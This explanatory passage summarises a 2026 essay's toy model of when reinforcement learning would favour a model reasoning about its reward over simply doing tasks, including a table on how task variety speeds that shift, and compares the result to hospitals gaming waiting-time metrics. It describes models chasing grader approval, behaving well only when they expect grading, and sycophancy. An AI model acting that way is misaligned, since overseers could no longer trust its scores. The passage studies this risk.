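*Physics of RL*, a 2026 online essay, uses a toy model to explore when training would favour reasoning about reward. In some rollouts the AI reasons about its reward, and in the rest it simply does the task. Each approach has its own success rate, and reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it succeeds more often than working directly. Both success rates improve with practice towards the same limit, and the approach the AI uses more gets more practice.

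With only one task, reasoning about reward can win out over the direct approach in two ways. It can start out more successful and spread before the direct approach catches up, or it can start out equally successful and improve much faster. But if reasoning about reward is rare at first, the direct approach gets nearly all the practice and may reach the limit first, leaving reasoning about reward with no advantage.

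A wider variety of tasks can change the outcome, because some of what a model learns on one task helps it with others. Working out what a grader wants may be useful almost everywhere, while a trick for one kind of puzzle may be useless elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of each improvement in reasoning about reward carries over to every other task, but only 1% of each improvement in a direct method does. With equal practice on every task, the relative speeds of learning are:

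| Number of tasks | Reasoning about reward | Direct methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 101 | 11 | 2 |

In the toy model, enough variety in the tasks can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more tasks this takes, and each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the number of tasks needed by about the same factor.

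This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as direct methods do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help a model that reasons about reward, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. One reader objected that the toy model ignores the effort needed to learn each skill, and that ordinary skills such as arithmetic may also carry over widely. The essay proposes experiments on language models to check the assumptions but does not report any.

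The essay does mention that researchers have seen such reasoning emerge in practice. If this reasoning became common, a model might adjust to a new reward as soon as it read about the change, and might behave well only when it expected to be graded. The model would then be more like the hospitals that cancelled operations while the government was measuring their waiting times. But its developers could still restore an earlier version or repeat the training, and they could change the reward without a vote.

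A closer resemblance would not make reform look more promising either. A model's good scores would then be as hard to trust as the official waiting times, because both might reflect only good preparation for the measurement.

### What the model evidence adds to the case for reform

Experiments on models show that changing which behaviour gets reinforced can redirect a system, even if nothing in it understands the change. This may help someone who believes that bad behaviour always comes from bad people and that incentives hardly matter, but at most it illustrates how a change in selection pressure can work. The hospital and school studies give more direct evidence that changing what is reinforced can also redirect institutions.

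The model results can't predict how far or how fast an institution will change. GPT-5's early figures showed 69% less sycophancy in its responses to free users, but this gives no reason to expect a similar fall in misreporting by hospitals. Any fall there would depend on who checks the records, what else the managers care about and whether they can block the new rule. A university considering new promotion criteria would learn more from measuring the research that Maryland's psychology department has produced since it adopted new criteria in 2022.
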